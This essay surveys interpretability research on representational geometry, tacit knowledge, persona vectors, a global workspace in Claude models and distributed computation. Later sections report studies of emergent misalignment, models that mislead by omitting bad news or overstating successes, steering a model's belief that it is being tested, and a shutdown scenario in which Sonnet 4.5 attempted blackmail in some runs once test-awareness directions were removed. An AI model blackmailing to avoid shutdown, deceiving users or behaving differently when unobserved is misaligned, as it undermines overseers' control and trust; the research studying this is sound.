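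Goodfire made the general case for this view in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), which began with four posts in May. The opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks. It compares ignoring them to trying to find out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. On this account, the shapes come from the training data. January and February appear in similar contexts more often than January and July do, so training places January closer to February than to July. Five months later, the same company published Cammarata's essay, the strongest case for explaining networks through single neurons. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because Cammarata's audits covered MLP neurons and most of the language-model curves are in the residual stream.

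The weekday and month circles, which Joshua Engels and colleagues described in 2024, are the standard examples. Others include curves for historical years and a surface for colours. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied a counting task. A model that breaks text into lines of a fixed width must track how many characters are already on the line, although its tokens vary in length. It represents this count along a smooth curve. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the counts in order and leave more room between them than a single straight axis would, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. If each count had its own unrelated direction, 40 would be no closer to 41 than to 5.

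### Tiling a curve with local features

Someone who prefers local explanations can reply that a curve can be cut into pieces. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, another post in the series, Goodfire describes a curve for temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. One sparse-autoencoder feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. With enough such features, every stretch of the curve has its own detector, and a local explanation can list them.

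Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this *tiling* from *capture*, where a small fixed group of features describes every point of the shape. ("Manifold" is the general term for a smooth curve or surface.) A dictionary captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to within ε if one group *S* of limited size satisfies

$$\left\| x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, D_i \right\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

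where $D_i$ is a feature's direction and $z_i(x)$ its activation. For the weekday ring, capture would need only the few directions that span its plane. Tiling could take seven, one for each day. In real models Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture, which they call dilution, with features that cover stretches of different lengths and partly overlap.

The result can be hard to interpret. Goodfire found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other. Reconstructing it took 23 features, with labels such as words that start with "Hor" and names for the parties in legal opinions. None of the labels is about rhyme. Goodfire chose this example to make its point, and an automatic procedure wrote the labels, but even better labels would each have described only one stretch of the curve.

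Both descriptions of a curve can be true, and a researcher can recover the shape from the tiles. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model from physics, which estimates for each pair of features whether activity in one makes activity in the other more or less likely. Comparing the features' directions isn't enough. On artificial data with known shapes, the method grouped the features correctly. But it had to use the relations between features, because a label such as "hot" doesn't include the fact that warm comes between mild and hot.

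Bhalla and colleagues also suggest why the dictionaries used in the search for directions are unstable. Features can divide the same curve into pieces in many equally good ways, so two training runs can produce different features for it. If this is right, the instability is evidence against treating the features as the network's parts, but not against the curve itself.

### Order, distance and the points in between

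Describing the values as a curve rather than a list of tiles adds the claims that they have an order and that both distances along the curve and points between known values are meaningful. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

The best-supported claim about the geometry of weekday activations is that they are arranged in calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked the average activation for each weekday in three language models. Seven points can be joined into a closed loop in 360 ways, and the shortest loop always followed the calendar. If the days were represented by seven unrelated directions at equal distances from one another, all 360 loops would be equally long.

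In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. These also form a ring, because when the model answers "Friday", it assigns most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

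They then steered the model from one answer to another by replacing its activation with each of 50 points along a path. The path either followed the curve or ran straight between the same endpoints. The table shows how closely distances in activation space tracked distances along the output curve, and how far steering moved the outputs from that curve (a smaller distance is more natural).

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along curve | Deviation, straight line |
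|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two distances measured along ordered paths grow with the number of steps between the points and so are bound to agree to some extent. The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made words that weren't days the most likely.

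Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the fit was poorer, with an R² of 0.47, but still better than the straight line's 0.24.

However, the fitted curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so a model steered along it unsurprisingly outputs "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way to Thursday. Whether the points between two days on the curve represent anything meaningful is a harder question.

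Steering a model smoothly around the ring of weekdays apparently doesn't change its output smoothly if the steering happens early in the network. Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2, which left most of the network to process the change. The output hardly moved near each day and then switched quickly to the next. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven low points, one at each day. The contrast between these points and the rest of the ring grew from layer to layer, roughly as expected if the days acted as attractors. Steering at layer 28 produced smooth changes, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported, but so late in the network a change in the state affects the output almost directly.

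The model represents the time of day, but in a direction off the ring of weekdays, so a point between Tuesday and Wednesday does not seem to stand for Tuesday evening. Engels and colleagues had found that times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

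Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that might fill the gaps, using 49,678 web excerpts that ended in a weekday. The preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days by about the same amount, and once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations fell into seven clusters. They caution that the words for the days only partly explain the sensitivity pattern, and that weekdays are an unusually discrete concept.

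A continuous quantity is a fairer test of interpolation. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions form a curve. Steering the activations along this curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted images, whereas steering them in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. They report matching distances here too, but they calculated the "output" positions from the activations, so that match is partly built in. The predicted images are independent evidence, and the clearest that intermediate points are meaningful, although they come from a small network with a very simple world.

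### The geometry of beliefs

Beliefs about hidden causes are another case where every point of a shape could mean something. Suppose that a source produces the letters A and B, and that it has one of three settings, which produce A with a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. An observer who doesn't know the setting has a belief, which is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. All such lists form a triangle, the simplest kind of *simplex* that isn't just a line, with certainty about one setting at each corner. After each letter *x*, the belief $b_i$ in setting *i* changes according to Bayes' rule:

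$$b_i' = \frac{b_i\, P(x \mid i)}{\sum_j b_j\, P(x \mid j)}$$

An observer who starts in the middle of the triangle and sees an A moves to (0.53, 0.33, 0.13).

The position in the triangle contains more information than the next prediction. An observer who is certain of the middle setting expects A with probability 0.5, and so does one who is evenly split between the other two. After both see an A, the first still expects another with probability 0.5, but the second expects it with probability 0.68. A network that predicts such sequences well has to distinguish these two states, even though its next output is the same for both.

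Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers represent belief states geometrically in the residual stream. If these states form a triangle, describing only its corners would leave out most of the model's beliefs. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a project to change a model's beliefs by steering along such shapes. Its author wants to apply this to a model's belief about whether someone is testing it. The post also connects the project to an old dispute among neuroscientists about whether "encoding" is a good way to think about neural activity, since an experimenter may be able to decode something that the system never uses.

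The weekday ring is a modest test of whether language models store uncertainty this way. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the seven days were the corners of a simplex, an even split between two days would lie halfway along the straight line between them. For days two apart, that point would be a full day's angle from each. Instead, the activations stayed about 0.2 days from the nearer one and moved towards the centre of the ring, from a radius of 0.56 to 0.43. The model seems to represent one of the two days, but more weakly. The test covers one concept at one position in the sentence, so it is weak evidence against belief geometry in networks trained on sequences with hidden causes.

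### A circle that the model does not add with

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August's position on the month circle by six steps, as the modular-addition results might suggest.

Using distributed alignment search, they found that the model combines the starting month and the number of steps in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token. A circle of months was not reliably present at that position until layers 22–25. When they copied the result from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered with the unreduced sum. For example, "six months after August" gave 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer as successes, this worked in over 60% of cases. The copied state also distinguished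 a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both correspond to September.

The model does use circles for the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. It uses the same circles for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Feucht and colleagues identified the circles from addition problems, then used them to change the model's answers about months. But they had to make the change ten times stronger than the natural signal, which suggests that these circles alone don't control the answer.

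So a researcher who saw the month circle and looked no further would have inferred the wrong algorithm. The model does represent months in a circle, though, and the circle reappears when the model prepares its answer.

Feucht and colleagues also found that the addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 belongs to one period, so a list of their labels would be short and quite informative. Two of them help to distinguish odd sums from even ones, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers.

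But as in Yip and colleagues' networks, the neurons within a period act as arrows that must be added together. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in each plane add up to an arrow pointing to 22's position on that plane's circle. A researcher can use the labels to find which neurons to look at, and the geometry to work out the number they produce together. Neither explains how the later layers turn 14 into February, which Feucht and colleagues leave for future work.

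## The view that some properties belong only to the whole system

A researcher could in principle find a neuron, a direction, a variable or a curve inside a network. Some philosophers and a few interpretability researchers think that a description of a network can be true, and can help predict what the network does, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to that description. If they are right, someone could correctly label every item in a network and still not know what the network believes or aims at.

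### A chess program and its queen

The best-known example predates today's networks. In *Brainstorms* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls how the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett calls the tendency an emergent property, in an innocent sense, of the processes the programmers wrote.

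He doesn't explain where the habit came from, but it could have arisen as follows. Suppose a program scores positions partly by counting the squares that its pieces can move to. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares. If White moves it to h5, it can move to 13. The more usual knight move to f3 gives the knight 2 extra squares but blocks the queen, which loses 3. The program will tend to prefer the queen move, although its code has no rule for moving the queen early and counts squares the same way for every piece.

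This program contains no rule about early queen moves. Its parts still explain the habit, because the habit follows from the counting rule and the rules of chess. The example therefore refutes the assumption that every habit has its own dedicated part inside the system, but it doesn't show that a habit can lack an explanation in terms of parts.

Dennett argues against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something means having a sentence-like formula for it in an inner code. One of Dennett's objections is that people believe far more than they could plausibly have stored. Most people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has thought about it. He also imagines two robots whose programs are equivalent but take different internal steps. Attributing the same belief to each robot predicts its actions equally well, so he concludes that both have it.

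The robot argument is less helpful for real networks. Dennett can stipulate that his programs are equivalent, but nobody can check every input to a language model. Two models that behave alike in every test may still behave differently on other inputs, and a difference in their internal steps may be the only advance sign of this.

### Rules that need something to apply them

Dennett gave a more general argument in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), which distinguishes three ways for a system to hold information. Information is explicit if the system stores it in a form that some part of the system can read, like a number in a spreadsheet. It is implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores explicitly. It is tacit if the system has it only as know-how, as when a pocket calculator adds correctly without looking up any truths of arithmetic.

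Suppose a chess player has an explicit rule for how knights move. To use it, the player has to notice when it applies, retrieve it and carry it out. If each of these skills needed another explicit rule, the player would need rules for using those rules, and so on without end. At some point the player has to act correctly without consulting a rule. Every system that uses explicit representations must therefore also have some tacit know-how.

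The same reasoning applies to features. If a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic" direction, a researcher still has to explain what activates that direction and how later layers use it. The explanation can include other directions, but eventually it has to refer to what the weights do.

This argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish where the explicit representations end. In an ordinary computer they can end at a very low level, with circuits that add or compare binary digits. A network could likewise have a readable direction for each of its goals, with only the arithmetic left tacit. Showing that a particular goal is tacit therefore requires evidence about that goal.

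### One set of weights for sixteen statements

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described such a case in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units that encoded the statement, 4 hidden units and one output unit, so it used the same 68 connections for every statement. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no separate group of weights stored the added statement.

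People normally treat beliefs and desires as separate causes. Someone may want to go to the office both to read her email and to talk to her assistant, and it makes sense to ask which of the two made her go this morning. Ramsey and colleagues argued that no such question makes sense for their network, because it stores everything it has learned in the same weights. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

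One could reply that the network's belief is the pattern of activation a statement produces. They answered that this pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people keep their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them.

Their comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it may have seemed in 1990. Sharing weights doesn't by itself prevent a network from having separable parts, since a change of axes can separate variables that every neuron mixes. Bushnaq and colleagues have since tried to split weights into pieces in a similar way. A network with four hidden units also has little room to keep 16 statements apart. Larger networks seem to be partly separable, since the facts in Shone and Dunlap's tests were spread over many neurons with mostly related meanings.

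### Choices without a stored reason

Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, applied Dennett's argument to neural networks in a 2024 essay. He argued against the strong linear hypothesis combined with the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation.

His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. In a much simplified case, the network first rates move A at 0.4 and move B at 0.6, where 1 is a certain win for the program. The search then finds that the opponent's replies to A lead to positions worth 0.7 and 0.8, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 0.9 and 0.1. A good opponent chooses the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 0.7 and B only 0.1.

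The program now plays A, contrary to the network's first estimate. It stores the final values, so the decision is explicit, as Smith accepts it is for AlphaZero too. But the reason for the decision, that B allows a strong reply, isn't written anywhere. It depends on all four positions and on how the search compares them. Four positions are easy to list, but if the program chooses A because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason may not be explicit in anything smaller than the whole system.

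The search leaves a record, and for many moves a patient chess player could probably summarise it in a phrase such as "B loses a rook". But the summary would be the player's work, and nothing guarantees that every decision has a short one. Smith uses AlphaZero to show that a system can choose well without representing its reasons, though he says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

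The same could be true of goals. Many animals behave as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but they do this through separate behaviours, none of which represents that aim. A language model might similarly mislead people because it tends to leave out bad news, agree with the user and overstate its successes. Each habit could have its own cause, in which case a search for a "deception" feature would find none of them. Smith therefore doubts any plan to make a model safe by cataloguing its features.

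In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong in the title. He now thinks the regress probably always ruled out versions in which a model understands each concept by activating a feature for it. The regress is strong evidence against the claim that features explain everything, but much weaker evidence that deception or any other particular trait lacks a feature. Smith still accepts the weak linear hypothesis.

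### Small levers for broad traits

If a trait came from many unrelated habits, one would expect to need many changes to control it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found that a single direction can be enough. Starting from a trait's name and a short description, they had a language model write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to bring it out. They then gave both kinds of instruction to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the activations over the answers and took the difference:

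$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding multiples of a trait's vector *v* to the residual stream made the models malicious, sycophantic or more likely to invent facts, depending on the trait. The state's position along *v* at the end of a prompt also predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. After further training, the shift along *v* correlated with the change in the trait at 0.76 to 0.97. However, the vectors for other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so some of the signal isn't specific to one trait.

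Emergent misalignment is a harder test because a broad trait appears without anyone training for it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. To look for the cause, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They found several latents that had become more active.

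The most influential latent, called the toxic persona latent, activated in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards it caused misalignment, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misalignment. Its activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

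Christina Lu and colleagues extended this work in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They collected activations for 275 roles in each of three open models and found that the roles differed most along an axis corresponding to how close each role was to the model's usual assistant character. Limiting movement along this axis made the models harder to manipulate with prompts that assign them another persona.

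These results are good evidence against a purely tacit account of these particular traits, since some compact part of the state strongly influences whether a model displays them. But the traits may be represented this way because people write so much about them. A model has to recognise malice and flattery in characters to predict text, so directions for these traits are useful for that task. The method also depends on researchers writing contrasting prompts, which they would not have thought to do for a tendency nobody had noticed or named.

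Having a simple way to control a trait also doesn't explain how the trait arises. In the chess example, a programmer could stop the early queen moves by subtracting ten points from any position in which the queen has moved before move eight, or make the habit worse by adding ten points instead. But the habit came from counting squares, and studying the penalty would never reveal that.

Directions that change a trait are also easy to find. By the same slope estimate that Arora and colleagues used to score neurons, a small push along any direction will change the trait a little unless the slope in that direction is zero. In one experiment, researchers pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It would be strange to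 conclude from this that the model stores its identity in tens of thousands of separate places.

A persona vector may also combine many causes. Because every block adds to the residual stream, *v* is a sum of differences, one for each block. If ten unrelated habits each contributed a tenth of *v*, adding *v* would still produce the trait. To explain the trait, a researcher would also have to find out what moves the state along *v* and what later layers do in response. OpenAI's result provides part of the explanation by suggesting that the training strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from text, but it doesn't explain why insecure code has this effect.

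### A workspace for the whole network

The global workspace theory of the brain makes a different kind of claim about a whole system, about how its parts share information. The theory holds that many specialised processes work in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

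They started with what a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one token *t* would affect the final layer at that token and at later tokens *t*′. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 text samples:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final state into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. On average over many contexts, moving the state along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could report from what it is about to write in a particular context.

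The *J-space* is the set of states formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. It is not a separate region of the network or a subspace. There are more directions than dimensions, and together they may span the whole residual stream. The J-space is small because only a few directions can be active at once, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

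To test whether models reason with these directions, the researchers swapped one for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers although the prompt doesn't contain the word. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state and left everything else unchanged, the answer became "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

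A stricter test used representations found without the J-space. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, then split each average into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. For 90 questions, the table shows how often swapping each part produced the new answer.

| Part swapped | New answer |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
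| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

So the smaller part has most of the effect, and much of what the remainder does seems to pass through the J-space as well.

Some uses of the same information don't depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed both answers, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an intermediate step but barely fell on multiple-choice and sentiment tests.

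The evidence for broadcasting is more mixed. If many processes read the same workspace, replacing "France" with "China" there should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did in that example. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

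The weights provide further support. MLP blocks in the middle layers amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a few attention heads were especially good at copying them between tokens. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off these heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

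They also rotated the whole set of J-space directions at random, which preserves every length and angle within the set. No group of heads relayed the rotated set nearly as well as the original. So although each J-space direction is local, whether it belongs to the workspace depends on how the weights of many other components line up with it. Belonging to the workspace is therefore, in a fairly strict sense, a property of the network's organisation.

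It is debatable how far the comparison with the brain holds. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) address the question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors, while it was in progress, and their questions led to some of the later experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

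Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge large differences between the workspace they found and the brain's. The brain's workspace sends information back to the processes that supplied it, whereas the broadcasting they found runs forwards through a single pass. They also didn't find clearly separate specialised processors. Their directions cover only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so they expect that they captured only part of the workspace.

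The distinction between "flexible" and "automatic" tasks is less secure than the swap results. The researchers suggest that one could *define* a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition. Intuition doesn't settle which tasks are automatic either. Suppressing the J-space impaired translation, which might seem automatic because a language model has surely practised it a great deal.

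The experiment most relevant to Smith's worry about tacit goals is one in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active while the model read the emails. Without intervention, it said in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed these directions, it said so in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its awareness of being tested was thus explicit enough to remove, although it still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs.

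Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not. This resembles a tacit goal but isn't the same thing, because a goal missing from the J-space could still be explicit elsewhere, in a form the model can't put into words. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 wrapped text at a fixed width, number words were absent from the J-space, and swapping them had no effect on where it broke the line. Yet Gurnee's earlier work had located a count for this kind of task on a smooth curve.

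## Whether a computation is distributed or merely copied

Removing part of a network often changes very little, as with the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The network may have spare copies of a part that can do the job alone, or it may spread the job over so many parts that no single one matters much. A researcher can explain one copy and add that there are others like it, but an explanation of a job that is spread out has to cover many parts jointly.

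### Why removing one unit can't settle the question

Suppose that two units always hold the same value and that later layers need only one of them. Removing one unit changes nothing, but removing both destroys the function. In the "they differ" example, removing either unit reduces the answer to a guess. A researcher who assumes that a function is located wherever removing a unit destroys it would wrongly conclude that the copied function is in neither unit, although each can perform it alone, and that the joint function is in each unit separately.

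A function can also survive the loss of a unit when no unit has a copy. For example, 128 units can store eight values, each +1 or −1, if every unit holds the sum of the eight values with a different pattern of signs reversed. To read one value, later layers flip the sign of each unit in which that value was reversed, then average all the units. With suitable patterns, the other seven values cancel out and the average equals the stored value. Setting one unit to zero shifts the average by at most 8/128, or about 0.06, which is far too little to change its sign.

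The table compares these cases and one more, in which two parts are both needed and each has a copy. "Dimensions" means the number of values that vary independently across the units.

| Arrangement | Remove any one unit | Keep only one unit | Dimensions | Units per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | No change | Still works | 1 | 2 |
| Two jointly needed parts | Guessing | Guessing | 2 | 1 |
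| Two jointly needed parts, each with a copy | No change | Guessing | 2 | 2 |
| Eight values spread over 128 units | Almost no change | Right 64% of the time | 8 | 16 |

Removing one unit at a time has nearly the same effect in three of the four arrangements. Keeping only one unit is more informative, because only a true copy still performs the whole computation. The third arrangement shows that a computation can be both copied and non-local.

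### What early studies of damage and editing found

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Ari Morcos and colleagues, made ablation a standard test of how much networks depend on single units. The researchers removed units and directions from image classifiers and found that networks that generalised well to new images depended less on any single unit or direction than networks that had memorised their training data. Units that responded selectively to one class of image were not especially important for overall accuracy. This seemed to weaken the case for single-neuron explanations, since the units that were easiest to label were not the ones the network needed most.

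Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class, though. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognise one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy class by class. They found that removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on particular classes, and that the unit's selectivity helped to predict which ones. So some of what had looked like distributed computation was specialisation by individual units.

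McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off units during training.

Some compensation, however, doesn't require a backup copy. McGrath and colleagues also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token. Suppose that an attention layer raises the score of "Paris" by 2.0 and a late MLP layer responds by lowering it by 0.8. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP layer's response, so the score falls by only 1.2. An experimenter would see 40% of the damage repaired, although no other component raises the score of "Paris".

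*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overcorrected. One cause was the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. This rescaling may therefore partly explain a small effect after ablation. An experimenter can separate a head's own contribution from the reaction to its loss by holding the later components at their original values and comparing the result with an ordinary ablation.

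A related problem affects causal tracing, a common way to locate a fact in a network. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then restores parts of the original state to see which ones bring back the right answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer would be best to edit, and they successfully edited facts in layers it had not picked out. The layers that tracing picks out should be the best ones to edit if they store the fact.

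An edit can succeed by adding a new answer that outweighs the old one, without changing whatever stored the old one, so the finding isn't enough to conclude that the model stores each fact in many layers. It is better evidence that tracing and editing measure different things. Shone and Dunlap's later tests, in which they switched neurons off, are more direct evidence that facts are spread out.

### Counting dimensions instead of units

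A more promising test is to remove the units that perform a function and measure how many dimensions it takes to restore that function. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, applied this test to a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters, designed so that its units would be easy to interpret. Many of its MLP units are "intersection units". Each multiplies the outputs of two detectors, which range from 0 to 1, so it is strongly active only when both detectors are.

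Removing any one intersection unit typically had almost no effect on the model's loss. Removing all of them, in every layer, raised the loss by 0.65 nats, equivalent to roughly halving the probability the model gives to the right next token. The units therefore matter as a group, but the computation could be either copied across them or distributed among them.

To tell these apart, Oskin recorded what one layer's intersection units add to the residual stream at each token *t*, then approximated it with a limited number of patterns:

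$$C(t) = \sum_i a_i(t)\,w_i \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{r} p_k(t)\,v_k$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation of unit *i* and $w_i$ is the fixed vector it writes. On the right, each pattern has a strength $p_k(t)$ that changes from token to token and a fixed vector $v_k$. The number of patterns, *r*, is the rank of the approximation. If all the units are copies with the same activation *a*(*t*), the left-hand sum is *a*(*t*) times the total of their vectors, so a rank of 1 is enough however many copies there are. Oskin replaced the units' real contribution with the approximation and increased *r* until the loss recovered.

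In the first layer, a rank of 4 restored 95% of the effect. The layer computes only a few distinct functions, each with about 180 units, and for each function a single unit's activation has a correlation above 0.9 with it. In the tenth and eleventh layers, restoring the same share took a rank of about 256 out of a possible 768. The functions there combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7 with them. Oskin's measure of redundancy fell from 183-fold in the early layers to 14-fold in the late ones. The late layers still have some redundancy, but they look more like the 128-unit code in the table than a set of copies.

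The high rank could also mean that the units are unrelated specialists, since 256 of those would need a rank of 256 too. The low correlations make this less likely but don't exclude it. If a pattern in the approximation mixes several specialists, no single specialist will match it, even though each has a clear job. The late layers contain some specialists. In the eleventh layer, one unit detected line breaks perfectly, and the best single unit was slightly better at detecting digits than the best weighted combination of the whole group.

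Oskin's clearest example of a distributed function responds to clause and sentence boundaries, at words such as "But", "If" and "When". It involves 21 units, and no single unit reproduces it. Its effect on the loss is real but small.

The figure of 256 may also be too high. At every layer, one pattern accounts for 74–90% of the variation in what the intersection units do, but in the eleventh layer this pattern alone restores only 3.7% of the lost performance, so the largest pattern is evidently not the most useful. If the approximation adds patterns in order of size, it includes some that hardly matter before it reaches those that do. Choosing patterns by their effect on the loss could produce a smaller set.

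It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary language models. Oskin trained the model with penalties that push each detector towards 0 or 1, and the results come from a single small model with one training run per version. Oskin suggests that ordinary transformers plausibly have a similar structure, but doesn't report the rank test for one. In the one direct comparison, a version of the model continued "The cat is much bigger" with "than", and the prediction depended on about 15 effective contributors, compared with about 1,200 in a conventional model of the same size.

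That version had an additional penalty on units that are active at the same time. With the penalty, changing a single unit was enough to edit a concept, compared with a median of 562 units without it. The model's predictions were about as good either way. This is fairly strong evidence that the amount of copying depends on how a network is trained and isn't fixed by the task. Finding that one network computes something redundantly is therefore weak evidence that another network must.

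### Different circuits for the same behaviour

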